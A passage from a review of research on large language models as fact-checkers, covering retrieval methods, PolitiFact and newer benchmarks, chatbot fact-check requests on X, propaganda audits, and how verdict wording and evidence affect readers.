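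The models were also inconsistent when they chose the studies themselves. Qi and Pan asked them five times to name three key trials of the lung-cancer drugs from memory. ChatGPT-4o named KEYNOTE-024 every time but KEYNOTE-042 only twice. The three models' most frequent choices also differed. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get verdicts based on different trials, even if every trial is real and the model describes each one accurately.

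## Evidence found by web search or taken from a curated collection

A search can find studies and reports that a model would not cite from memory, but the verdict then depends on which documents the search returns. Some systems search the live web, while others search a curated collection, which is a set of documents chosen in advance. With either method, many errors can occur before the model weighs the evidence.

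### From a claim to a list of links

The simplest search query is the claim itself, but a false detail in the claim, such as a wrong date, can keep the search from finding the page that would correct it. Niwa and colleagues had a small Llama model write a keyword query for each claim in their Japanese test set. They instructed it to target the concrete facts, use words likely to appear in official documents or news reports, and add enough context to distinguish the subject from others with similar names.

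The search engine then ranks the pages. In a curated collection, software often converts the claim and each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and chooses the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the claim's. This finds documents on the same topic, but they may contain no evidence about the claim. Niwa and colleagues' web searches left an average of 9.4 pages per claim, and only two claims had none. But annotators used just 667 of the 10,011 different pages as evidence, and many claims remained unsettled.

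Ten full pages can be too much text to process, so the system selects passages. Some systems give the model only the snippets shown under each search result, which may omit the sentence that settles the claim. Others download a few of the top pages in full, if the websites allow it. The model must also decide which passages to rely on, and having to do this lowered the scores of the four open models that Niwa and colleagues tested.

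After searching the web, the model gives its verdict and may cite some of the pages it found. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) counted the links that three models gave when checking claims from the social network X. xAI's Grok-4.3 averaged about 22 links per verdict, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about four, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano one. Few readers will open 22 links, but a single link may not cover every part of a claim.

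### PolitiFact's ratings with and without search

DeVerna and colleagues compared verdicts based on memory, web search and a curated collection for the same 6,137 claims, which PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and asked for one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "not enough information" (NEI).

For the curated collection, GPT-3.5 summarised 24,451 PolitiFact articles. Two people compared 100 of the summaries with the original articles and found at most three with minor inaccuracies. For each claim, software added the three, six or nine most similar summaries to the prompt. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the models when the prompt contained six summaries.

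| Model | Memory | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | not tested | 0.84 | not tested |
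| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

Answering from memory, the nine standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, while random guessing would score about 0.16. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did little better. DeVerna and colleagues report an average gain of 0.06, but only for the three that improved. The fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, lost 0.03, so the average gain across all four was about 0.04.

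Web search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. It lowered the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and of the Thinking version, which included none. The cause may have been a problem with Google's search feature at the time, because Singh and colleagues later found that search raised the macro-F1 of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.68 to 0.78 on their claims.

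The summaries helped every model, and GPT-4o, the best standard model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.90. Across all the tests, the summaries raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%, which is so large partly because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o with web search started at 0.76 and improved by 21%. More evidence did not always help. GPT-4o mini scored 0.89 with summaries alone, while its search version scored 0.81 with both summaries and the web.

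The models were poor at recognising when they lacked the right summary. They typically answered NEI on fewer than 10% of claims. The rate was nearly twice as high for claims rated "Pants on Fire", for which the software was less likely to find the matching summary, so the models may have responded to its absence to some extent. But when DeVerna and colleagues compared the NEI answers with the cases where the matching summary was missing, both precision and recall were low. Models often gave a rating without the summary and abstained when they had it. With nine summaries, GPT-4o's precision averaged 0.97 over the six ratings while its accuracy was only 86%, which suggests that most of its errors were needless abstentions. (A rating given without the matching summary is not always a mistake, since a related summary or the model's own knowledge may be enough.)

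### When the evidence includes the verdict

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limit on these models is "whether they have access to the right information in the first place", rather than how they reason about it. However, each summary in their collection ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the matching summary was among the top three for 96% of claims and the top six for 98%. A program given the top six could therefore have been right on 98% of claims by recognising the matching summary and copying its verdict, without considering any evidence.

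The test therefore partly measures how well a model can look up a published answer. Removing the verdicts would have made it more informative but wouldn't have fully solved the problem, because GPT-3.5 was instructed to focus each summary on the article's main conclusion. The web search results have a similar weakness. GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini's in 44%. The models may also have retrieved the article in other cases without citing it.

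Even with the verdict in the prompt, the models differed a lot. Llama 3.2 3B was given the same summaries as GPT-4o and scored 0.38. GPT-4o with both search and summaries identified only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims, and the figures for the other ratings suggest that it labelled most of the rest "False". Access to the right information was therefore not enough for every model. The tests with misrepresented studies are further evidence of this, since models often accepted a false claim even when given the study it distorted.

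The results are still useful for claims that somebody has already checked. False claims circulate for years, and a system that finds the existing fact-check and reports its verdict can save people from repeating the work. The stronger models had to pick the right summary from several on similar subjects, each with its own verdict. The test used PolitiFact's wording of each claim and named the speaker, which made this easier than it might be in practice. The match may be harder to find when a reader half remembers a claim or asks about it in another language.

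DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, where a new claim has no matching summary. The closest cases in their data are the 2% to 4% of claims for which the software missed the matching summary, and the models did not reliably abstain on those claims.

Vu-Minh, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Evidence-Augmented Large Language Models for Misinformation Fact-Checking*, are more positive about models without evidence. On 1,267 PolitiFact claims, they found that large models such as GPT-4.5 beat older fact-checking systems even without evidence, though this doesn't show that the models are accurate enough to rely on. They also found that smaller models might be usable only with retrieved evidence.

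### Which sources the models cite

DeVerna and colleagues also examined the links that the two GPT search models provided. The models cited fact-checking sites most, followed by news outlets and government websites, and rarely cited universities or research organisations. PolitiFact was the most common source, and the top ten also included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN.

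NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score the reliability of news sites, rates nearly 99% of these sources as generally credible, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. The sources also leaned left on a scale that runs from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to +1, for a site that only Republicans shared. PolitiFact scores about −0.3. The lean remained after DeVerna and colleagues excluded PolitiFact, and when they used a different list of reliability scores.

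This measure is based on who shares a site, so it is only indirect evidence of the slant of the site's articles. A model that selected only reliable sources could still appear to lean left if Democrats share such sources more often. The search engine or the model could also favour left-leaning sites, and the study cannot separate these explanations. It also did not test whether the choice of sources made the verdicts unfair to either party. Conservative readers may still trust a verdict less if it rests mostly on sites popular with Democrats.

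Singh and colleagues compared the sources that models cited with sources that people had chosen. Their claims come from Community Notes, which are short corrections that users of X write for misleading posts. X displays a note once people with differing views have rated it helpful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the websites a model cited and those in the notes was 0.62 for Grok-4.3, 0.13 for GPT-5-nano and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

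When Singh and colleagues gave the models the links from the notes, Grok's overlap rose to 0.94 and its macro-F1 by 2 percentage points, although it cited about a third fewer pages. GPT-5-nano's overlap rose to 0.56 and its macro-F1 by 1.5 points. Gemini's overlap did not increase, and its score fell slightly. These gains may overstate the value of choosing better sources, because people who had already worked out the answer supplied the links, and the reference labels came from the same notes.

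### Searches that find nothing useful

Searching can make a model more willing to give a verdict even when the results don't justify one. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) studied this in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*. They had GPT-4o write fake news stories about events that never happened, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, or about real events with a wrong date, place or participant. They split the stories into 697 claims, 165 of them true, and asked GPT-4o to check each one, first from memory and then with up to five results from a search that used the claim as the query.

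| Claims | Evidence | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 697 | memory | 49% | 4.7% | 45% |
| | search | 69% | 13% | 16% |
| 165 true | memory | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| | search | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| 532 false | memory | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| | search | 70% | 13% | 16% |

(In the remaining cases, GPT-4o gave the right verdict for a wrong reason.)

Search cut the share of claims without a verdict from 45% to 16%. It added 138 correct verdicts but also raised the number of wrong verdicts from 33 to 92. Search was therefore worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong verdict is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of a correct one.

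All of the improvement came from false claims. On true claims, GPT-4o's share of correct verdicts fell from 87% to 67% when it used search. The overall figures don't show this drop because most of the claims were false.

Yao and colleagues examined the 92 wrong verdicts. The search returned irrelevant results in 55 cases and no results in 10, and GPT-4o reasoned badly in the other 27. This gives some support to the view that finding information is the main problem, though bad reasoning accounted for 29% of the errors.

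The search found nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of them, and only 10 of those verdicts were wrong. Yao and colleagues suggest that the prompt caused the guessing, because it introduced search results and then gave an empty list, which GPT-4o may have treated as a sign that the claim was false. Guessing "false" works well in a test where three-quarters of the claims are false, but it would be wrong for a true report of a local event that no website had covered yet.

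### Keeping existing fact-checks out of the evidence

A test of how well a system judges evidence has to stop it from finding the answer in a published fact-check. One way is to block certain websites. AVeriTeC excludes only the article that the claim came from, so the system can still find another organisation's fact-check of the same claim. CHEF, a Chinese dataset, blocks a list of fact-checking and misinformation sites, but any site missing from the list remains available.

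Niwa and colleagues' list of approved domains avoids this gap, but it includes newspapers, which can report what fact-checkers found. The risk is smaller because their claims come from chatbot answers, which nobody had fact-checked individually before.

The evidence can also have a cut-off date. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) allows only pages published before the claim, which should exclude any later fact-check of it. The cut-off depends on accurate page dates and doesn't remove older fact-checks of a rumour that has returned. It also excludes good evidence published after the claim, so the test is harder than checking an old claim in practice.

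Neither method stops a model from remembering a fact-check, so newer benchmarks use claims from after the models' training. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, tested how well this works on 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory. Software then extracted the evidence from this text and from the professional fact-check, paired up similar statements, and calculated

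score = (total similarity of the pairs) / (number of statements in the professional fact-check)

If the professional fact-check has four statements and the model's closest matches have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the score is 2.4/4 = 0.6. The threshold was 0.6 for two of the three similarity measures, and a claim counted as "contaminated" only if it reached the threshold on all three.

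Between 17% and 29% of the claims did so, depending on the model. One was about an English town that had cancelled its New Year fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Fact-checkers reviewed the claim in December 2025, but the event took place in 2022 and was reported in the news at the time.

"Contaminated" is a harsh label for some of these claims. One was that a 19-year-old had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028, and the models already had information on his year of birth and the minimum age of 30 for senators. A good checker should use such information, which is different from reproducing a published verdict, but scores on these claims are still a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. With web search available, Gemini 3 Flash had a macro-F1 of 61% on its contaminated claims and 50% on the rest, the largest gap of the six models. The gap was not statistically significant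 for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

Knowledge from training also appears to help models find the right page more directly. He and colleagues counted how often two of the models switched to searching for a different aspect of the claim. Qwen3.5 switched 1.24 times per claim on subjects where it had little knowledge and 0.89 times where it had more. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern.

### Results on newly emerging claims

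VeriTaS is the best available test of whether search helps when there is no fact-check to find. Its latest set has 1,000 claims from the first three months of 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models tested. Many come with pictures or videos. The models could make up to five searches per claim and received only pages from before the claim's date.

A model rates each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (acceptable), with 0 for "not enough information". The table shows accuracy after sorting the ratings into three groups, along with the average squared error. The squared error is about 1 for a rating of 0 and (1 − (−1))² = 4 for a completely reversed verdict.

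| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | Squared error, no search | Squared error, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 0.453 | 0.183 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.632 | 0.275 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.636 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 0.701 | 0.353 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.2% | 87.2% | 0.675 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% | 0.826 | 0.841 |

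Search greatly helped the newer models, so finding published verdicts cannot explain all of its benefit in earlier tests. With search, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 14 points, but its squared error also rose slightly. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that search led GPT-4o to abstain less and make more outright mistakes.

The claims differ from those people see online in two ways. Fact-checkers rarely review true claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had language models write corrected versions of false ones. These corrected claims make up about half the set. A model might detect their style, although a separate test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro found no consistent advantage on them. The set also has almost no claims labeled "not enough information", and the whole benchmark has only 94 among its 25,000 claims.

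The results of He and colleagues look much worse. They kept only the 154 claims that were uncontaminated for all six models on every similarity measure, and no model with web search reached a macro-F1 of 56%. The highest accuracy was 64%, below the 68% that answering "refuted" every time would have scored. These claims are unusually hard because they exclude any that one of the models already had much information about. About a fifth also have the label "not enough evidence", which VeriTaS hardly tests.

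Singh and colleagues' results fall between these two. Their test used the most recent claims from 2025, labeled only "true" or "false". The three models with web search had a macro-F1 of 76% to 84%, and no model without it exceeded 72%. But the searches could return published fact-checks, and GPT-5-nano often cited a Japanese fact-checking site for claims about Japanese politics.

For some new claims, no search can find the answer because nobody has published it yet. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed around this problem, with 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. For each event, the test includes the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day itself, and three days after. Human reviewers decided whether each set of evidence was enough to settle the claim.

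| Evidence available | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| On the day | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

The more capable of the 22 models that Xu and colleagues tested often recognised that the early evidence was not enough. But a high score on the early evidence is weak proof of good judgement, because a model that always answered "ambiguous" would be right 84% of the time. With the evidence from three days after the headline, that model would be right only 34% of the time.

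## Chatbots as public fact-checkers and their effect on readers

People who ask a chatbot about a claim choose their own questions, often while a story is still developing. The wording of the answer, as well as its accuracy, affects what they believe afterwards.

### Requests to Grok and other chatbots

Anyone on X can tag the chatbot Grok in a reply to a post, and Grok usually posts an answer underneath within seconds. "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X added it, according to the online publication Indicator. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot that answers on X, between February and September 2025. These requests were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. Republicans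 were more likely than Democrats to ask Grok and less likely to ask Perplexity.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on a 10% sample of replies that tagged Grok and contained phrases such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". The sample contained 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, which implies about 8,000 a day in total. People also tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post, and a language model classified 24% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

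If Grok's verdicts are right, about half of the posts that users doubted were true. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. It gave a mixed verdict on a fifth of all the posts it answered about. Wack and Warren checked a sample of the posts with a Perplexity model that had web search. Where that model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

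Human fact-checking rarely helps people who doubt something true. Wack and Warren cite figures that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those by Snopes, another American fact-checking site, rate a claim as true or mostly true. Community Notes, the corrections that X users write, cannot confirm a post, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors still wrote 2,981 notes supporting posts in the sample. X displayed a note of any kind on only 3.3% of the posts.

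Professional fact-checkers also disagree about these posts, which makes it hard to establish how often Grok is right. On 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, with Grok's bot 54.5% of the time and with Perplexity's 57.7%. In a later version of the study, which Wack and Warren describe, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 188 posts 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). When both bots rated the same post, one called it true and the other false 13.6% of the time.

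Use outside X is harder to count. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about one in ten American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. Many more people see AI answers without asking for them. *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, quotes Google's figure of 2.5 billion people a month using AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

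### Foreign propaganda in chatbots and search engines

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one such as "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

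In mid-July 2026, the researchers put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met all three criteria about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question.

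AI summaries in search engines also debunked the stories more often than not, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries debunked them most of the time, Microsoft Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, while Google showed one for all but three.

NPR used a looser test to compare these tools with ordinary search results. An AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed this test less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed it more often. The test is lenient on both AI tools and search engines, because a search engine passed if it returned one good link among several bad ones, and a chatbot passed if it put a caveat at the end of a misleading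 answer.

Meta AI gave an answer of this kind when asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a story. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. The answer did not mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation.

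Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. NPR's results are still encouraging for chatbots, since its strict test required a clear correction at the start of the answer. The results contrast with an earlier audit by NewsGuard (2025), in which ten chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time. However, the two tests used different claims and scoring, so the difference does not measure progress.

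### Viral claims before and after a fact-check

Full Fact found more cause for concern in a trial reported in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters asked ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini a neutral question before publishing each fact-check. They asked again after publication to see whether the article had changed the answers.

In five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and six after. Some involved several models. Before publication, for example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Models also mistook real material for fake, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

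Publishing a fact-check often helped chatbots correct their answers. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave a correct answer afterwards, and Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to correct their answers about fake images of Earth from the Artemis II space mission. But two other Gemini models still called an image of Earth real. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly claimed he was not the mayor.

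Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the trial does not give an error rate. Thirty-nine errors would be alarming in 100 answers but much less so in several thousand. The list does show what kinds of mistakes models make and that a published correction does not always fix them.

The way Full Fact queried the models may also have caused some errors. It used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model, instead of the websites and apps that most people use. OpenAI objected to this, and to prompts that contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The objection has some merit, because 27 of the 33 errors before publication concerned pictures or videos. When asked about an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan, ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the back of a bus, which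 suggests that neither model had access to the image. But people also paste links into chatbots, and a model that cannot open a link should report this instead of guessing.

Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. By then, Full Fact's articles were probably online, where Gemini could find them. Testing through an API also does not always make a model look worse. Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

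### The same questions every day

For its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Repeating the questions can show whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day, which asking once cannot show. Staff assessed several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

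The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and on some of the more sensitive ones, none repeated the central falsehood. Their mistakes were mostly about when and where an answer applied. Some presented old figures or policies as current, which matters when someone is asking about a benefit or a legal right. Several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. They also named sources inconsistently. In a handful of cases an answer changed substantially from one day to another, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

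A true/false label would hide some of these problems. A rule that applies only in England is wrong for a Scottish reader, so the verdict depends on who is asking. A single check would also overstate a model's reliability if it fell on a day when the model answered well.

### How the choice of questions shapes an audit

The three audits' results seem to differ largely because the audits used different kinds of questions and claims. Full Fact's benchmark includes civic questions whose answers public bodies publish and update. Its trial tested chatbots on viral claims just before Full Fact published its own fact-checks, when there may have been little reliable material to find. NPR's stories had first appeared up to seven months before the test, and NewsGuard had already written a report on each. Morgan Wack, who also studied the Grok requests, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when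 doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The same chatbot could therefore do well in NPR's test and badly in Full Fact's trial.

NPR's audit and most of Full Fact's trial also used false claims, whereas about half of the posts that users ask Grok to check may be true. The share of true claims can change which chatbot looks better. Suppose chatbot A recognises 75% of false claims and 95% of true ones, while chatbot B recognises 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones. B would score higher in an audit that used only false claims, but if half the claims were true, A would be right 85% of the time and B 75%.

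The wording of a question also matters, because a question that assumes a false story tests whether a chatbot will challenge the person asking, which a plain "is this true?" does not. Google may be right that people rarely ask questions like NPR's, but Wack and Warren's data cannot confirm this because they searched only for plain requests to verify something. The language of the question can also change the answer, and NPR asked only in English. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten false claims favourable to China, and found that Mandarin speakers were far more likely to encounter the false versions.

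### Correct, wrong and unsure verdicts

An accurate chatbot does not necessarily make its readers better informed. DeVerna, Yan, Yang and Menczer tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (*PNAS*, 2024). They randomly assigned people to see true and false political headlines alone, with verdicts from an early version of ChatGPT, or with human fact-checks. Another group could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts.

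ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks by people did. The overall result conceals different effects:

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| True | true (correct) | more willing to share it |
| True | false (wrong) | believed it less |
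| False | unsure | believed it more |

The last row is surprising, because an "unsure" verdict might seem harmless. A reader who expects a checker to catch falsehoods may take its failure to reject a headline as evidence that the headline is true. But the evidence for this effect is limited. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, so at most a tenth of them received an "unsure" verdict, and something particular to those few headlines could have influenced the result.

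Among people who could choose whether to see the verdicts, those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines but no more likely to believe true ones. This comparison is weaker than the others because people who chose to look may have already differed from those who didn't.

Renault and colleagues found a more favourable result in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by language models made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. The models were newer than the one in the 2024 experiment, so better verdicts may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different material. When Renault and colleagues told participants which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

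### What evidence and explanations add

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its verdict, and may also provide the text behind it. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, the researchers separated the effects of these two kinds of help. They recruited 208 people online and showed each of them eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict, a percentage for its certainty and two evidence documents that the participant could open with a click. The researchers varied whether the verdict was right, whether the system was certain, and which explanation came with it:

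- A verdict explanation described how the evidence led to the verdict.
- An uncertainty explanation pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted, and how this affected the system's certainty.
- The control text only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Most named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the verdict was correct, certain or explained. Those who received explanations used the evidence less, but turned to it when an explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents.

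Warren and colleagues describe evidence as a key ingredient in how people judge an AI system's output. But the study design made evidence unusually easy to use, because the documents were in the same window and the researchers told participants to concentrate on deciding whether to accept the verdict. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, where the evidence was behind links, participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Readers can also find a document useful but misjudge it, for example by studying a real paper carefully and still missing that it tested cells and not patients.

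Participants found the explanations especially helpful when the system was right or highly confident, but readers most need help when it is wrong. An explanation that sounds convincing may also give readers a reason not to open the evidence, and those most inclined to trust the system are the most likely to skip it.

### Confident wording in five languages

Readers also judge an answer by how confident it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin for *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They prompted three models from 2024 to express certainty or doubt when answering exam questions, and asked native speakers how strong these expressions were.

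Across the languages, GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers it worded with near-absolute certainty, including 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. The larger Llama 3.1 model was wrong in 39% of such answers and the smaller one in 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but the Llama models were about equally accurate whatever words they used, so readers could not use their wording to spot mistakes. This is a calibration problem in which confidence is expressed in words instead of percentages.

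Rathi and colleagues measured the effect on readers by asking bilingual people difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied heavily on confident openings in every language. In Japanese, where the models hedged most, they were also more likely to rely on hedged answers than in English. The extra hedging did not make overreliance less likely, possibly because Japanese speakers read "I think" as politeness or habit.

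Readers may rely too much on a chatbot's verdict even when it leaves out expressions of confidence. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied even more on plain answers than on ones that expressed strong confidence. If the same is true of fact-checks, a bare "false" may persuade a reader more than "I am certain this is false". However, the participants were answering trivia questions they probably knew little about, and people may resist a plain verdict when it contradicts a political belief.

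### What a verdict should show its reader

These findings suggest that a verdict should show whether the system used a source, which passage decided the matter and what would change the answer. If someone asks whether the ferry to an island has stopped running this week, a useful reply might be:

> That is false, according to the ferry company's website, which I checked at 9 a.m. today: "All sailings are running as normal." A later notice from the company would change this.

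A reader can check each part of this reply, but most of Grok's answers give readers much less to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

**Whether a source was used.** In the earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people relied less on wrong AI advice when answers included links, even though few clicked on them. The researchers had chosen sources with correct information, so seeing the sites' names may have been enough to make people reconsider. On a live system, a respected name could instead make a wrong verdict more convincing. NPR describes a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Models also attach citations to answers that come from memory. A label such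 as "from memory" or "after a web search" should therefore come from the software's logs, not from text the model generates about its process. Even then, the label would show only that a source was available, not that the model relied on it. None of these user studies tested such a label.

The proposal to show readers which passage decided the verdict has the best support, because participants in Warren and colleagues' study valued the evidence in every condition. The passage should appear beside the verdict, since so few people follow links. It should also include the source's name and a date. Warren and colleagues hid where their documents came from, but participants still tried to work out how reliable the sources were. A date would expose many of the outdated answers in Full Fact's benchmark. A short quotation can still mislead if the next sentence contains the important limitation, so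 readers need an easy way to open the surrounding text.

The uncertainty explanations come closest to telling readers what would change a verdict, because they showed where the evidence conflicted. But they described the system's certainty and did not name the missing fact that would reverse the verdict, so the study supports the idea only indirectly. The 2024 headline experiment gives another reason to try naming that fact. "Unsure" alone may make a false headline more believable, whereas "I found no report from the airline, and the only source is an anonymous post" gives the reader a reason to wait. Researchers would need to compare the two versions on both true and false claims, because a detailed list of doubts could also make people reject something true.

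The order of these parts matters as well. Meta AI's warning about the *Le Point* story was accurate, but a reader who stopped after five paragraphs would not have seen it. Wack was sceptical of caveats that come after a long series of false statements. A limitation that could reverse the verdict should appear in the same sentence as the verdict or in the next one.
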